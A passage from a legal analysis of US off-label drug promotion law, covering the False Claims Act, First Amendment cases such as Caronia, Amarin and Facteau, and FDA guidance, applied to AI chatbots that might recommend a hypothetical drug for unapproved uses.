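The company replied that its representatives' statements were too remote from the eventual claims because doctors had made their own decisions in between. It also argued that Franklin had to prove its representatives had lied about the drug, since truthful promotion, even if off-label, was not fraud.

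In August 2003, Judge Patti Saris refused to end the case before trial. The company could be liable if Franklin proved that its marketing had caused doctors to write prescriptions that led to improper Medicaid claims, which she considered a foreseeable result. On her reasoning, the claims for payment could themselves be the false statements, so Franklin did not also have to prove that the company's representatives had lied.

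Warner-Lambert, by then part of Pfizer, agreed in May 2004 to pay $430 million, so no jury weighed the evidence. The company agreed to plead guilty to two felony counts of misbranding and pay a $240 million criminal fine. It paid another $83.6 million to the federal government and $106.4 million to the states to settle the civil claims. Criminal and civil liability rested on much of the same conduct, but the crime was shipping a misbranded drug, while the civil wrong was causing the government to pay improper claims.

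The theory does not apply to every off-label prescription. If Medicaid covers an off-label use because an official reference list supports it, the claim is not false on this ground, no matter how the doctor first heard about the use. Much off-label cancer treatment would fall outside the theory for that reason. Cestramide for migraine might well not be on any such list, because its trials are few and conflicting.

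The False Claims Act differs in a way that matters for AI companies, because it applies to anyone who knowingly causes a false claim, whether or not they make or sell the drug. It would still be hard to prove causation if a doctor made an independent decision after reading an AI answer, or to prove knowledge if the company was unaware that its product was recommending the drug.

A language model trained on articles like the allegedly ghostwritten ones could repeat a drug company's marketing claims years after the payments stopped, without anyone at the AI company knowing where the claims came from.

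### Whether the rules are clear enough

Klasmeier's main complaint about the intended-use rules is that companies can't tell in advance what they may say. Almost any evidence can be relevant to intent, and FDA maintains that even accurate scientific speech about an off-label use can show it. Companies therefore rely on what they call "safe harbors", policies describing communications that FDA does not intend to challenge. FDA has developed these policies over more than sixty years through regulations, guidance and informal statements. Klasmeier objects that the 2021 rule acknowledged the safe harbors without guaranteeing protection to companies that follow them.

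She bases the objection on the First Amendment and on the Fifth, which requires laws to give fair notice of what they prohibit. A vague rule about speech is especially troubling because cautious people will avoid saying lawful and useful things. Sidley, her law firm at the time, similarly called the new test "potentially standardless" in *Four Ways FDA's New Intended Use Regulations* (2021).

FDA answered the vagueness objection in the Federal Register notice. It said that a law must give an ordinary person a reasonable chance to know what it prohibits, but that the Supreme Court has not demanded "meticulous specificity". Courts assess intent every day and have repeatedly rejected claims that the drug statute is too vague. FDA added that the regulation has changed little since 1952, that manufacturers have had little difficulty understanding it, and that guidance and worked examples help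 them apply it.

FDA's answer is a strong prediction of what a court would say about the regulation as a whole, but it is less convincing about how easily companies can follow the rule. Manufacturers probably would not have spent six years fighting over one sentence if they had found the rule easy to understand. A commenter also asked FDA to put its safe harbors into binding regulations, because FDA's guidance does not bind the Department of Justice, which brings the prosecutions. FDA declined, saying this was beyond the scope of the rule.

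Most of this uncertainty is about which evidence can show intent. It is clearer whose intent matters, except when an outside company might count as a drug company's representative. This is somewhat reassuring for the owner of a general chatbot who has no ties to a drug company. A vendor under contract to a drug company faces uncertainty about both whether its intent matters and which evidence can show it.

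### What to ask about each speaker

Whether a drug company, model developer, vendor or deployer has unlawfully promoted a drug depends on these questions:

1. Does the company make, pack, distribute or sell the drug, or speak as a representative of one that does? If not, its own wishes about the drug do not establish the drug's intended use.
2. Is there evidence that a responsible company intends the drug for the unapproved use? Its statements, the product's design or the way it distributes the drug may show this. Knowing that doctors prescribe the drug off-label is not enough by itself.
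3. Does the AI answer count as labeling or advertising? For labeling, it has to supplement or explain the drug in connection with its distribution and sale. For advertising under section 352(n), a manufacturer, packer or distributor has to have issued the answer or caused someone else to issue it.
4. Did the company ship or deliver a misbranded or unapproved drug, or cause someone else to do so? Without this, there may be an objectionable statement but no offense under the parts of section 331 described here.
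5. Did the company knowingly cause someone to bill a government program for a use that the program does not cover? A company with no drug to sell can still be liable on this ground.

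## When truthful off-label promotion is protected speech

Under the government's theory, misbranding depends on a drug's intended use and doesn't require a false claim, so a drug company can commit it even if everything it tells doctors about an off-label use is true. The company's main defense is then that the First Amendment protects its speech. One federal appeals court accepted that defense in 2012, but another upheld convictions in 2023 after prosecutors had used truthful promotion as evidence.

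### The test for commercial speech

US courts protect commercial speech less than political speech. The usual test comes from *Central Hudson* (1980), in which the Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on promotional advertising by electric utilities. Judge Chin, in *United States v. Caronia*, lists its four parts:

1. The speech must concern a lawful activity and must not be misleading. Otherwise the First Amendment does not protect it.
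2. The government must have a substantial interest at stake.
3. The restriction must directly advance that interest, and to a material degree.
4. The restriction must not be more extensive than necessary.

The government has the burden of justifying the restriction. Two later cases made that harder when the speech is about drugs.

*Thompson v. Western States Medical Center* (2002) concerned compounding, in which a pharmacist mixes a drug for a particular patient. Federal law let pharmacies sell compounded drugs without FDA approval only if they did not advertise particular drugs. The government defended the ban as a way to distinguish pharmacists from manufacturers, arguing that a pharmacy that advertised a drug was probably making it in bulk. The Supreme Court agreed that protecting the approval process was an important interest, but it struck down the ban because the government had other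 ways to protect it. The Court said that restricting speech must be "a last — not first — resort". It also rejected the argument that the government could keep truthful information from people because they might make bad decisions with it.

In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Court considered a Vermont law about records of what individual doctors prescribe. Drug companies could use the records for marketing only if the doctor consented, but academic researchers could use them without consent. The Court held that drug marketing is protected expression and applied "heightened" scrutiny because the law singled out one kind of message and one kind of speaker. It didn't decide how strict that scrutiny should be, since the law failed even the *Central Hudson* test.

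A ban on off-label promotion resembles the Vermont law, since it restricts drug companies but not doctors or professors.

### *Caronia* and the Xyrem sales pitch

Alfred Caronia sold Xyrem for Orphan Medical. The drug's active ingredient is GHB, a powerful depressant notorious as a date-rape drug. As of October 2005, FDA had approved it only for narcolepsy patients with cataplexy, a condition that weakens or paralyzes the muscles. The label carried FDA's most serious type of warning, and a single pharmacy in Missouri supplied the drug nationwide.

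Caronia's pay depended on his sales, and company rules forbade him to answer questions about off-label uses. On October 26 he met a doctor who was secretly helping federal investigators. After stating the approved use, Caronia said the drug was also "going to" insomnia, fibromyalgia and restless legs, and he mentioned Parkinson's disease and multiple sclerosis. He agreed that it could treat chronic pain and daytime fatigue. He called it "a very safe drug", cited reports of patients as young as fourteen, and told the doctor which diagnosis codes to give insurers. A week later he introduced the doctor to a physician whom Orphan paid to promote Xyrem. That physician said he had treated children under thirteen.

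Orphan and the physician pleaded guilty. Caronia went to trial, where a jury convicted him of conspiring to introduce a misbranded drug into interstate commerce, a misdemeanor. The judge sentenced him to a year's probation, 100 hours of community service and a $25 assessment.

On appeal, the government argued that it had punished a conspiracy to distribute a misbranded drug and had used Caronia's words only as evidence of the drug's intended use. Two of the three judges disagreed. Chin wrote for them that prosecutors had highlighted the promotion more than forty times in their closing arguments without telling the jury that it was evidence of intent. The trial judge had also instructed the jury that a manufacturer's representatives "are not permitted to promote" unapproved uses. The majority concluded from this record that the government had prosecuted Caronia for his speech.

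The majority then applied *Central Hudson*. It found that off-label use is lawful, that promoting it is not inherently misleading, and that the government's interests in drug safety and the approval process are substantial. But the ban failed the third part of the test because doctors may still prescribe off-label and other people may encourage them to, so silencing only the manufacturer does little to keep patients away from unapproved uses. It also deprives doctors of information that might help them. The ban failed the fourth part because the government had less restrictive options. It could require disclaimers, sort off-label uses into safety tiers, make companies list all intended uses when they first apply, cap off-label prescriptions, or prohibit particularly worrying uses, as Congress has done for human growth hormone.

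The majority read the misbranding statute as not criminalizing truthful promotion of an approved drug for off-label uses. It did this instead of striking the statute down because courts prefer to read a law in a way that avoids a constitutional problem. The ruling covers only approved drugs whose off-label use is lawful. The majority also assumed, without deciding, that the government may use promotion as evidence of a drug's intended use, if that is really how the government uses it.

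Judge Livingston dissented, arguing that the law often makes an otherwise legal act illegal because of its purpose, and lets the government prove that purpose with the person's own words. An employer may deny a woman a promotion because of her attitude but not because of her sex, and the employer's remarks can show which was the reason. Similarly, Caronia was free to sell Xyrem, but not for whatever purpose he chose.

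She worried more about the drug approval system. A hardware store may sell turpentine, and a customer may lawfully take it as a painkiller. If lawful use were enough to protect promotion, she wrote, the store could advertise turpentine for pain without asking FDA, as long as nobody could prove the claim false. Yet that claim is what makes turpentine a drug under the statute. If approval for one use allowed promotion for all uses, companies would also have little reason to test new ones, and FDA could no longer weigh a drug's risks against its benefits for a particular use. She thought it sensible to restrict only manufacturers, since they are the ones who can undermine the system by not applying for approval. She added that a ban on a broader class of speakers would probably fail *Central Hudson*.

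The majority limited its ruling to approved drugs, which excludes turpentine, but its argument from lawful use doesn't really explain why the line should fall there. Livingston also objected to the alternatives on practical grounds, arguing for instance that a cap on off-label prescriptions would require data from countless doctors and could deny some patients effective treatment. The majority offered little evidence that its alternatives would work, but the government had the burden of showing that they wouldn't.

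### *Amarin* and the wording of a true claim

FDA read *Caronia* as a ruling about one badly argued trial. A drug company soon challenged that reading in a federal trial court in New York, and Judge Engelmayer (2015) rejected FDA's interpretation in *Amarin Pharma, Inc. et al v. United States Food & Drug Administration*.

Amarin made Vascepa, a purified fish oil that FDA had approved for people with very high levels of triglycerides, a type of blood fat. The company wanted the approval to also cover patients on statins whose levels were still high, but less extreme. FDA had agreed to the design of a trial in this group, and the trial met its goals, with a 21.5% difference in triglycerides between Vascepa and placebo. But FDA refused approval because trials of other drugs had meanwhile shown that lowering triglycerides didn't necessarily prevent heart attacks and similar events. In its letter,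 FDA warned that Vascepa might be misbranded if Amarin marketed it for the new group. Ten days later, Amarin and four doctors sued. By Amarin's figures, more than half of Vascepa prescriptions were already for patients in this group.

Amarin wanted to give doctors 13 journal articles, a summary of its trial, two statements of the results, and a cautious claim about heart disease that FDA already allowed on fish oil supplements. FDA accepted most of this, as long as people with suitable training shared the articles and summary in educational or scientific settings, separately from marketing material. But it reserved the right to prosecute if Amarin's sales staff approached doctors to promote the off-label use, even if everything they said was true.

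Engelmayer ruled that under *Caronia*, truthful and non-misleading speech could not be the act that constitutes misbranding, regardless of who in the company spoke or whether a doctor had asked. The speech in *Caronia* was itself a salesman's unprompted pitch. FDA objected that this ruling would undermine the approval system. Engelmayer replied that the government could have appealed *Caronia* and had chosen not to.

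He then went through the disputed wording:

| Point in dispute | FDA | Amarin | Engelmayer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why FDA refused approval | Evidence does not establish a heart benefit | There is "current uncertainty" about the benefit | Amarin's wording, but with "benefit, if any" |
| Guidelines that recommend drug treatment | Based on outdated science | Add a sentence about them | Leave it out: disputed, unnecessary and closer to advocacy |
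| Three trials of other drugs that found no added heart benefit | Disclose them | Unnecessary, or else explain that they were not designed to test this question | Disclose them, with Amarin's explanation |
| "Supportive but not conclusive research" suggests that omega-3s may reduce heart disease | Potentially misleading for a drug | Add that Vascepa does not replace statins or a healthy diet | Allow it with the added sentence |

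The doctors would also learn that FDA had not approved the use, that a study of heart outcomes was still running, that public insurance might not pay, and whether the trial's researchers had financial ties to Amarin. The ruling was preliminary and left the parties free to argue for further changes.

### Truthful speech as evidence in *Facteau*

The main case on the government's side, *United States of America v. William Facteau*, concerns a medical device, but the rules on intended use are nearly the same for drugs. According to Lipez (2023), a company called Acclarent developed Stratus, a tiny balloon that surgeons place in the sinuses. FDA cleared it in 2006 as a spacer to fill with saline after surgery, but Acclarent had designed it to release a steroid called Kenalog. The company had matched the balloon's pores to the thickness of the steroid, and saline ran straight out.

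FDA told Acclarent in 2007 that it needed a new clearance before marketing Stratus with other therapeutic agents, but the company never got one. Acclarent trained its sales representatives to ask surgeons "probing" questions that would prompt them to bring up steroids. Its former chief executive, William Facteau, maintained that this kept the conversations within FDA's policy on answering unsolicited questions. Stratus brought in $33.5 million between 2008 and 2011.

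A jury acquitted Facteau and the head of sales, Patrick Fabian, of conspiracy and wire fraud, and found no intent to defraud or mislead. It convicted them of ten misdemeanors for distributing an adulterated and misbranded device, and the judge fined Facteau $1 million and Fabian $500,000. Tyler writes in *U.S. v. Facteau* that the verdict followed a string of government losses going back more than fifteen years.

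The trial judge had told the jurors they could not convict "based solely on truthful, non-misleading statements" but could treat such statements as evidence of intended use. The defendants had wanted her to say that truthful statements could never create a new intended use. The appeals court upheld her refusal, relying on *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), in which the Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use an attacker's own words to prove a racial motive for an assault.

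Lipez distinguished *Caronia* in several ways. The prosecutors' evidence included internal messages, the marketing plan and the balloon's design as well as sales talk. The jury convicted because Stratus lacked the necessary clearance, and it rejected the theory used against Caronia, that the labeling lacked adequate directions. Facteau and Fabian made strategic decisions, while Caronia's whole job was to promote the drug.

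McConnell, a former federal prosecutor who writes about drug and device law, calls the opinion "at war with itself" for admitting truthful speech as evidence of intent when the convictions were for offenses that don't depend on intent. This criticism seems to confuse two meanings of "intent." The misdemeanors didn't require an intent to deceive, but the government still had to prove that Acclarent offered Stratus for a new use.

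The court's distinction is convincing here because the pores would have been evidence of what Stratus was for even if no salesman had spoken. Cestramide would be a harder case because the same drug treats seizures and perhaps migraine, so its design doesn't show which use the manufacturer intended. Prosecutors would need other evidence, such as internal messages or training materials.

### Where the courts stand

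The appeals courts disagree less than these outcomes suggest. Lipez cites decisions from the District of Columbia and Seventh Circuits that also allow speech as evidence in such cases, and points out that *Caronia* assumed the same. Engelmayer agreed, writing that if a company rewarded doctors with resort vacations for prescribing its drug off-label, its truthful statements could help show what the vacations were for.

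The law is unsettled when a company ships an approved drug and truthful promotion is the only sign of a new intended use. On Engelmayer's reading of *Caronia*, the government would lose such a case in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, the states the Second Circuit covers. The First Circuit didn't need to decide the question in *Facteau* because the jury instruction ruled out a conviction on truthful statements alone. Steptoe's article *Vanda Pharmaceuticals Inc. v. FDA* notes that the Supreme Court declined to hear *Facteau* in 2024, and quotes the trial judge's remark that the regulatory scheme "needs to be rethought".

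Vanda's 2025 lawsuit in Texas raises the separate question of whether FDA can make a company add a warning it disagrees with. Vanda wants to send doctors three published studies of its sleep drug Hetlioz for jet lag, a use FDA has repeatedly refused to approve. Fierce Pharma's *After Hetlioz's rejection in jet lag disorder, Vanda sues FDA* reports that a doctor and a frequent flier joined the suit. FDA's 2025 guidance recommends telling doctors that safety and effectiveness for the unapproved use have not been established. Vanda believes they have been, and argues that FDA is forcing it to express an opinion it rejects.

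Steptoe expected FDA to answer that the guidance is only a recommendation and that Vanda could show in some other way that its statements were truthful. FDA has called the guidance "speech-enabling", according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Discourages Off-Label Guidance Suits as Challenges To Entire Approval Authority*. Later in 2025, Vanda agreed to pause much of its litigation against the agency, according to Fierce Pharma's *Vanda and the FDA make nice, agreeing to squash several disputes*. It is unclear whether the pause covers the speech suit.

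Free-speech rulings have not ended cases involving large payments. Two employees of Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson company, sued it in 2012 over alleged off-label promotion of two HIV drugs, and the federal government declined to join them, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Janssen's Appeal $1.6 Billion False Claims Act Verdict Raises Constitutional Questions*. In 2024 a jury found for the employees on the off-label claims and for the company on the kickback claims, as Janssen (2026) acknowledges in its appeal brief. The award was $1.6 billion. The appeals court heard arguments in March 2026, and the case was still pending in late June, according to Radick's *More Developments in the Constitutional Challenge to the False Claims Act* (2026).

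The employees describe the promotion as misleading, according to Bloomberg Government's *J&J Unit to Fight Historic $1.6 Billion False Claims Act Award*. If they are right, *Caronia* would not protect the promotion. Amarin had also asked for protection against False Claims Act suits, but Engelmayer found that request premature.

FDA also faces pressure from outside drug law. In August 2026, a federal appeals court revived a First Amendment challenge to limits on describing food as easy to digest, according to the Institute for Justice's *Major Ruling in Favor of True Food Labels* (2026), an announcement by the plaintiffs' lawyers. The ruling is weak evidence of how a court would treat off-label promotion, because food doesn't go through anything like drug approval.

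### Who decides what is misleading

Prosecutors in *Caronia* did not argue at trial that the sales pitch was false or misleading, even though Caronia had called a drug with FDA's most serious warning "very safe". Because nobody tested whether the statements were true, the leading decision on truthful promotion gives almost no help in judging whether a claim about a drug is true.

In a prosecution, the jury would decide whether a statement was misleading. The jurors in *Facteau* found that the government hadn't proved its charge that the labeling was false or misleading. A company that sues before it speaks, as Amarin did, can have a judge decide instead. FDA will have its own view in either case. Judge Engelmayer advised companies to consider asking for it, but he edited Amarin's disclosures himself instead of deferring to the agency.

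The judge had unusually good evidence. FDA had agreed to the trial's design and confirmed the result in writing, and both sides accepted that he could rule without further fact-finding. Few off-label uses have evidence like this. A judge ruling on Cestramide would have a few conflicting trials, no FDA review, and probably experts who disagreed.

FDA objected that the heart disease claim was "potentially misleading". Engelmayer held that this wasn't enough, because the government has to show a real harm, not just speculate about one. He also considered the audience, and thought doctors could understand that "supportive but not conclusive" research falls short of proof. Patients might not, so the same sentence could be acceptable in a letter to cardiologists and misleading in an advertisement to the public. Livingston had criticized the *Caronia* majority for not addressing this difference.

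Omissions are probably the most common way for a true statement to mislead. Vascepa did lower triglycerides, but a doctor who heard only that might assume it also prevented heart attacks, so the disclosures were important. FDA also wanted any summary of the trial to report the change in each group as well as the difference between the groups. Engelmayer preferred to give doctors more information when the need for a disclosure was debatable, but he left out the sentence about treatment guidelines.

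The Cestramide answer is similarly flawed because it omits the trial that found no effect. If a sales representative gave a neurologist that answer, FDA could reasonably call it misleading, and the First Amendment would then give the company no protection. The company would be in a much better position if the representative described all three trials and said FDA had not approved the use.

Engelmayer approved Amarin's wording based on what scientists knew in August 2015. Because new evidence could make that wording misleading, he made the company responsible for keeping it accurate. He also recommended that companies check and script their off-label statements in advance. He warned that a company that lets its sales force discuss off-label uses without a script risks a misbranding case if what they say turns out to be one-sided or incomplete.

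## When the drug company runs the chatbot

Judge Engelmayer advised drug companies to script what they tell doctors about off-label uses. A company that puts a chatbot on its website gives up much of that control, because the chatbot composes a new reply to each question. In other ways this is the simplest of the five Cestramide settings. The company that runs the chatbot also sells the drug, so it is clear whose intent counts, and the answer is obviously connected to the drug's sale.

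FDA has separate policies on software from drug companies, on unsolicited questions to a company, and on research that a company sends to clinicians. All three can cover a single chat, and they are hard to apply together.

### Why the chatbot's replies count as labeling

In a draft guidance on "prescription drug use-related software", FDA (2023) defined the category by two conditions:

1. A drug company, or someone acting on its behalf, distributes the software.
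2. The software shows users something that supplements, explains or is otherwise "textually related" to one of that company's drugs.

The Cestramide chatbot meets both conditions, and it would still meet them if the company had hired a software firm to build and run it. FDA excluded from the policy developers who are "unaffiliated with the drug sponsor", even if they intend their software for use with a particular drug. An independent developer's app that explained how to take Cestramide would not be covered, even if its text were identical to the company's.

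The draft covers whatever the software presents to a patient, caregiver or clinician, including sounds and screens, "whether static or dynamic". This seems to include replies that a model generates on the spot. FDA treats all this output as labeling, whether or not the software is also a medical device. The agency relies mainly on the textual connection that the Court found in *Kordel*, the pamphlet case. In a footnote, FDA acknowledges that the Court also considered whether the pamphlets and the products were part of one distribution program. A shared program should be easy to show when the chatbot is on the manufacturer's own website.

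FDA divides labeling into FDA-required labeling, which the agency reviews and approves along with the drug, and promotional labeling, which is generally everything else. An app's output can become required labeling if, for example, good trials show that patients do better with the drug and app together than with the drug alone. A chatbot that answers questions would normally produce promotional labeling, even when its replies are dry and accurate. Promotional labeling has to be truthful, balance benefits against risks and reveal important facts about the drug.

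The company also has to send promotional labeling to FDA on Form FDA 2253 when it first uses the material and again when the output changes. In the draft's examples, a security patch doesn't require a new form, but a new welcome video about the drug does. This works for screens designed once, but a chatbot might give thousands of different replies a day. The company could perhaps submit the greeting, the suggested questions and a sample of replies, but FDA's examples, which are about pill sensors, symptom diaries and an insulin dose calculator, don't show whether a sample would be enough.

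FDA (2026) announced the final guidance on October 20, 2026, and confirmed that it will in most cases treat what a companion app displays as promotional material. It addressed the announcement to drug companies and "their technology partners", which suggests that it still means to leave out unaffiliated developers. The final text is the best source for the exact boundary, since FDA may have reworded the 2023 definition.

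When the draft came out, the law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) warned drug companies that the draft could expand their liability for off-label promotion. The concern is understandable, because if every reply is labeling, a reply that recommends Cestramide for migraine is labeling for an unapproved use.

### Questions that nobody prompted

Drug companies can discuss off-label uses with people who ask. In a 1982 letter, FDA agreed to treat the reply to a genuine outside inquiry as a personal communication between the company and the person asking. The current version of this policy is FDA's *Responding to Unsolicited Requests for Off-Label Information* (2011). Its public health rationale is that a company usually has better and more current information about its drug than others who might answer online. FDA still listed the document as a draft in early 2026.

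A request is unsolicited only if it comes from someone "completely independent" of the company. If the company or its representatives prompted the request in any way, FDA considers it solicited and may treat it as evidence of a new intended use. A company prompts a request, for instance, when its sales representative mentions an unapproved use and invites a doctor to ask for more, or when its phone number spells out a word that hints at off-label information.

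The example closest to a chatbot is a website where visitors choose a disease from a menu and get a prepared answer about the company's drug. FDA regards any resulting requests for off-label information as solicited. It does the same if visitors can type in search terms and the site returns off-label information beyond what they asked for.

A company that receives an unsolicited question may answer it under these conditions:

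- **Place:** The off-label information goes only to the person who asked, in private. FDA includes requests that people submit privately through a company's website, so a chat that only the user can see could qualify. If someone asks in public about the company's drug by name, the public reply should explain that the use is unapproved, link to the label and give contact details for the medical department.
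- **Author:** Medical or scientific staff generate the answer, and sales and marketing staff have no input.
- **Scope:** The answer covers only what the person asked. If the question is broad, the staff narrow it first.
- **Evidence:** The answer includes unfavorable results, and it provides complete articles instead of just the company's summaries.
- **Enclosures:** The person also receives the label, a reference list, the important safety information, and prominent statements of which uses FDA has approved and that this is not one of them.
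- **Records:** The company keeps the person's name, address and affiliation, a record of what it sent, and any follow-up questions.

In return, FDA does not intend to use the answer as evidence of a new intended use, or to apply the disclosure rules for promotional labeling. A company that answers differently has not automatically broken the law, but it loses this assurance.

This policy covers questions from patients as well as doctors. It is hard to reconcile with the software policy, though, because a chatbot's reply to an unsolicited question is also software output, and FDA did not explain in the 2023 draft how the two policies fit together. The sensible reading is that a reply meeting all the 2011 conditions keeps its protection even if it appears in a chat window.

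### Research that the company sends to clinicians

The January 2025 FDA guidance that Vanda challenged covers the reverse case, in which the company starts the conversation. It applies only to communications with health care providers who prescribe or administer drugs to individual patients.

The company has to start from something published, such as a complete journal article, a treatment guideline, a textbook or material from an online medical reference like UpToDate. The underlying studies must be scientifically sound, but they don't all have to be randomized trials. The company may add its own presentation if it also provides the publication, identifies which parts it wrote and doesn't go beyond the publication's findings. FDA's policy doesn't protect presentations that use jingles, celebrity endorsements or emotional appeals unrelated to the science, such as FDA's example of a picture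 of a basket of puppies.

Besides the statement that Vanda objects to, the recommended disclosures include the approved uses, the label, contraindications, serious risks, authors' financial ties to the company and the limitations of each study. The company should also disclose conflicting conclusions from other sound studies. A company that sent neurologists the two favorable Cestramide trials would have to mention the third if it was well designed.

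Two of the recommendations are especially hard to follow in a chatbot. FDA wants companies to keep this material apart from promotion of approved uses, on a separate web page that the promotional pages don't link to directly. It reasons that clinicians who see both together may assume the drug has been proven for all the uses mentioned. A chatbot that answers a question about seizures and then one about migraine in the same window mixes the two.

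The company should also check, each time it shares a publication, that later research hasn't refuted it. FDA gives the example of drugs used to treat minor heart rhythm abnormalities after a heart attack. Doctors once widely believed this treatment would help patients survive, and some publications recommended it. A trial by the National Institutes of Health then showed that the drugs corrected the abnormalities but that patients who took them were two and a half times as likely to die. A chatbot that still had the older publications in its library could share them with a clinician who had no reason to suspect a problem.

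If a company follows the recommendations, FDA does not intend to treat the communication "standing alone" as evidence of a new intended use, even if the company knows that doctors are prescribing the drug for that use. FDA also doesn't expect the company to submit the material when it first shares it. The agency published the guidance with a notice that it was not yet for implementation, because the White House budget office was still reviewing its information-collection provisions.

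### One conversation, turn by turn

Suppose the maker of Cestramide opens its chatbot to patients as well as doctors. A woman writes that she still has frequent migraines after trying two approved preventive drugs, and asks what else she could take.

Nobody at the company prompted this open question, so it looks unsolicited, but she didn't ask about Cestramide. In a similar example in the 2011 draft, someone asks in a public forum which drug can treat a condition. FDA recommends that a company not respond if the question doesn't name its drug and the drug isn't approved for that condition. Her chat is private, so the example doesn't strictly apply. But the company should still answer only what she asked, and the chatbot can't narrow her question to Cestramide without being the first to mention the drug. The 2025 guidance doesn't help the company because she is a patient. If the chatbot tells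 her that Cestramide may reduce the number of attacks, the company has produced labeling that suggests an unapproved use, and none of these policies protects it. It would be safer for the chatbot to say that it can discuss only the approved uses of the company's drugs and that she should ask her doctor.

Suppose the chatbot gives that reply, but the page then displays suggested questions, including whether Cestramide can help with migraine. If she taps that one, her request names the drug, but the company supplied the words, so the request is solicited. The button works much like the disease menu in FDA's example. It is also software output, so it may count as labeling that suggests an unapproved use even if nobody taps it. It probably makes no difference if a model generated the suggestion, because the company still presented it on its own website.

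The chatbot accurately answers that FDA has not approved Cestramide for migraine, then offers to summarize the trials, and she accepts. This resembles the sales representative who mentions an unapproved use and invites questions, so her request is again solicited, and neither the 2011 draft nor the 2025 guidance protects an answer to it. FDA does recommend asking clarifying questions to narrow a request, but this offer expands hers. Chatbots often end their replies by offering more help, and a drug company would need to turn that off for off-label topics.

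Later, a neurologist opens the same chatbot. She ignores the suggested questions and asks whether there is evidence that Cestramide prevents migraine. Her question is specific, private and unprompted, so the 2011 draft fits it well. Under the draft, the company may answer, but the standard Cestramide answer would fail several of the conditions. It omits the trial that found no effect, the articles, the label and a statement that the use is unapproved. The company would also have to ask for her name, address and affiliation, which many chatbots don't do.

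The requirement that medical or scientific staff generate the answer is harder to satisfy. The company could argue that its medical staff generated the answer by choosing the chatbot's sources and writing its instructions. But FDA recommends training these staff to narrow down questions, give unbiased answers and document them, which suggests that it expects a person to handle each request. The company could avoid the problem by having the chatbot pass the question to the company's medical department.

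If the neurologist had tapped the suggested question instead, her request would have been solicited, and the 2025 guidance would fit better. The chatbot could give her the published trials, if they were sound, along with the disclosures. Any summary it wrote would count as the company's own presentation and have to stay within what the articles found. The company would also need to confirm that she was a clinician and move the exchange to a page without promotional content. A button that could be defensible on a page for neurologists could therefore be a serious mistake on one for patients.

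### Whether an unplanned answer shows intent

Now suppose the company instructed the chatbot to discuss only approved uses and tested it before launch, but the chatbot still tells a patient that Cestramide may reduce migraine attacks. The 2011 and 2025 policies were both written for cases where somebody at the company decided what to send, so they are of limited use for an answer that nobody planned.

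The company has a reasonable argument that the answer doesn't show its intent. Its instructions are written evidence that it was offering the drug only for seizures, and no employee wrote or approved the answer. In the 2025 guidance, FDA also says it won't necessarily rely on a communication to establish a new intended use just because the communication falls outside the policy. If the company corrects the mistake quickly, the answer looks more like a malfunction than deliberate marketing.

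The government could reply that intent is "objective" and that the sentence appeared on the company's own website, where a patient would take it as the company's view. FDA considers claims made "by or on behalf of a firm", including implicit ones. A written ban on off-label promotion also doesn't settle what a company intended. Orphan Medical had such a ban, but it paid a physician to promote Xyrem and pleaded guilty in the case over the drug. A court should therefore probably consider the company's other choices as well as the chatbot's instructions.

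Some of those choices could help show what use the company intended. If the company gave the chatbot the two favorable migraine trials to search and left out the third, it could hardly claim that it wanted the chatbot to discuss only seizures. That claim would also be hard to make if its marketing department had judged the chatbot's success by the number of new migraine patients. In *Facteau*, the size of the balloon's pores helped to show what the device was for, and the documents a chatbot searches could be similar evidence. If they were all approved labels, that would support the company's claim, although the model could still repeat what it had learned about migraine in training.

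The company's knowledge matters too. Lopez-Martinez's shopping assistant recommended off-label uses even when it had the drug's label, so a drug company that launched a chatbot without testing for this could not easily claim to be surprised by the result. Still, foreseeing an occasional error is different from wanting it, and the government's case would be much stronger if the company had read the chat logs, seen repeated answers about migraine and changed nothing. The 2021 limit on using a company's knowledge as evidence would not protect the company, because it doesn't cover knowledge of what the company's own website tells patients.

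A single stray answer is therefore weak evidence of intent, but a pattern that the company knew about and tolerated is strong evidence. If the reply is labeling, the government can also argue that it suggests a use FDA never approved, or that it is misleading because it omits the third trial. Neither argument depends on whether anyone planned the reply.

The company's best response might be that a chatbot's reply isn't labeling if nobody at the company wrote it and only one patient saw it. A judge might agree, because Kordel deliberately distributed his pamphlets and FDA's guidance doesn't bind the courts. The argument would be harder to make if the company had already submitted the chatbot to FDA as promotional labeling on Form 2253.

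## When a drug company pays the AI vendor

A drug company that wants software to favor its products can pay a company whose software doctors already use instead of running its own chatbot. The closest precedent involves simple pop-up alerts rather than a language model. In 2020 Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that made electronic health records software, admitted taking kickbacks from "a major opioid company" for using that software to influence what doctors prescribed.

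### The Practice Fusion alerts

Practice Fusion's software showed doctors clinical decision support alerts while they worked on patients' records. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, drug companies could pay to sponsor an alert and help design it. Sponsors allegedly chose the guidelines behind an alert, set the criteria for when it appeared, and sometimes drafted its text. Some alerts did not reflect accepted medical standards.

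The criminal case was about a single alert on pain. Practice Fusion asked the opioid company for nearly $1 million to create it. The money came from the opioid company's marketing department, which also influenced the alert's design. Both companies expected the alert to make doctors prescribe more extended-release opioids, and Practice Fusion cited the likely return on investment to sell it.

Prosecutors charged Practice Fusion with soliciting and receiving a kickback and with conspiring with the opioid company to break the kickback law, both felonies. It was the first criminal action against a vendor of health records software. The case ended in a deferred prosecution agreement, which meant prosecutors would not try the company if it met certain conditions. Practice Fusion had to publish documents about its conduct and report any evidence of kickbacks paid to other vendors. It could still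 use sponsored alerts, but an independent organization had to approve each one first.

Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million in total, including a criminal fine of about $25.4 million and nearly $1 million in forfeited proceeds. The other $118.6 million settled civil claims by the federal government and the states. The total covers more than the alerts, because some of the civil claims had nothing to do with drug companies. For example, the government alleged that Practice Fusion had obtained an official certification by misrepresenting what its software could do. The civil settlement also covered thirteen other sponsored alerts, but the company's admissions were limited to the criminal case.

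Neither felony charge was for misbranding or off-label promotion. The prosecutors' case was about what the opioid company had bought, and it would have been just as strong if the alert had recommended only approved uses.

### What makes a payment a kickback

The federal Anti-Kickback Statute, 42 U.S.C. 1320a-7b(b), applies both to the company that pays a kickback and to the one that takes it. To convict either of them, the government has to prove these elements:

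1. The defendant offered, paid, solicited or received something of value. It can be cash, but also a free service or a trip.
2. The payment was for business, or meant to induce it. This includes referring a patient, ordering a product, and "arranging for or recommending" that someone else order it.
3. A federal health program, such as Medicare or Medicaid, may pay for the product.
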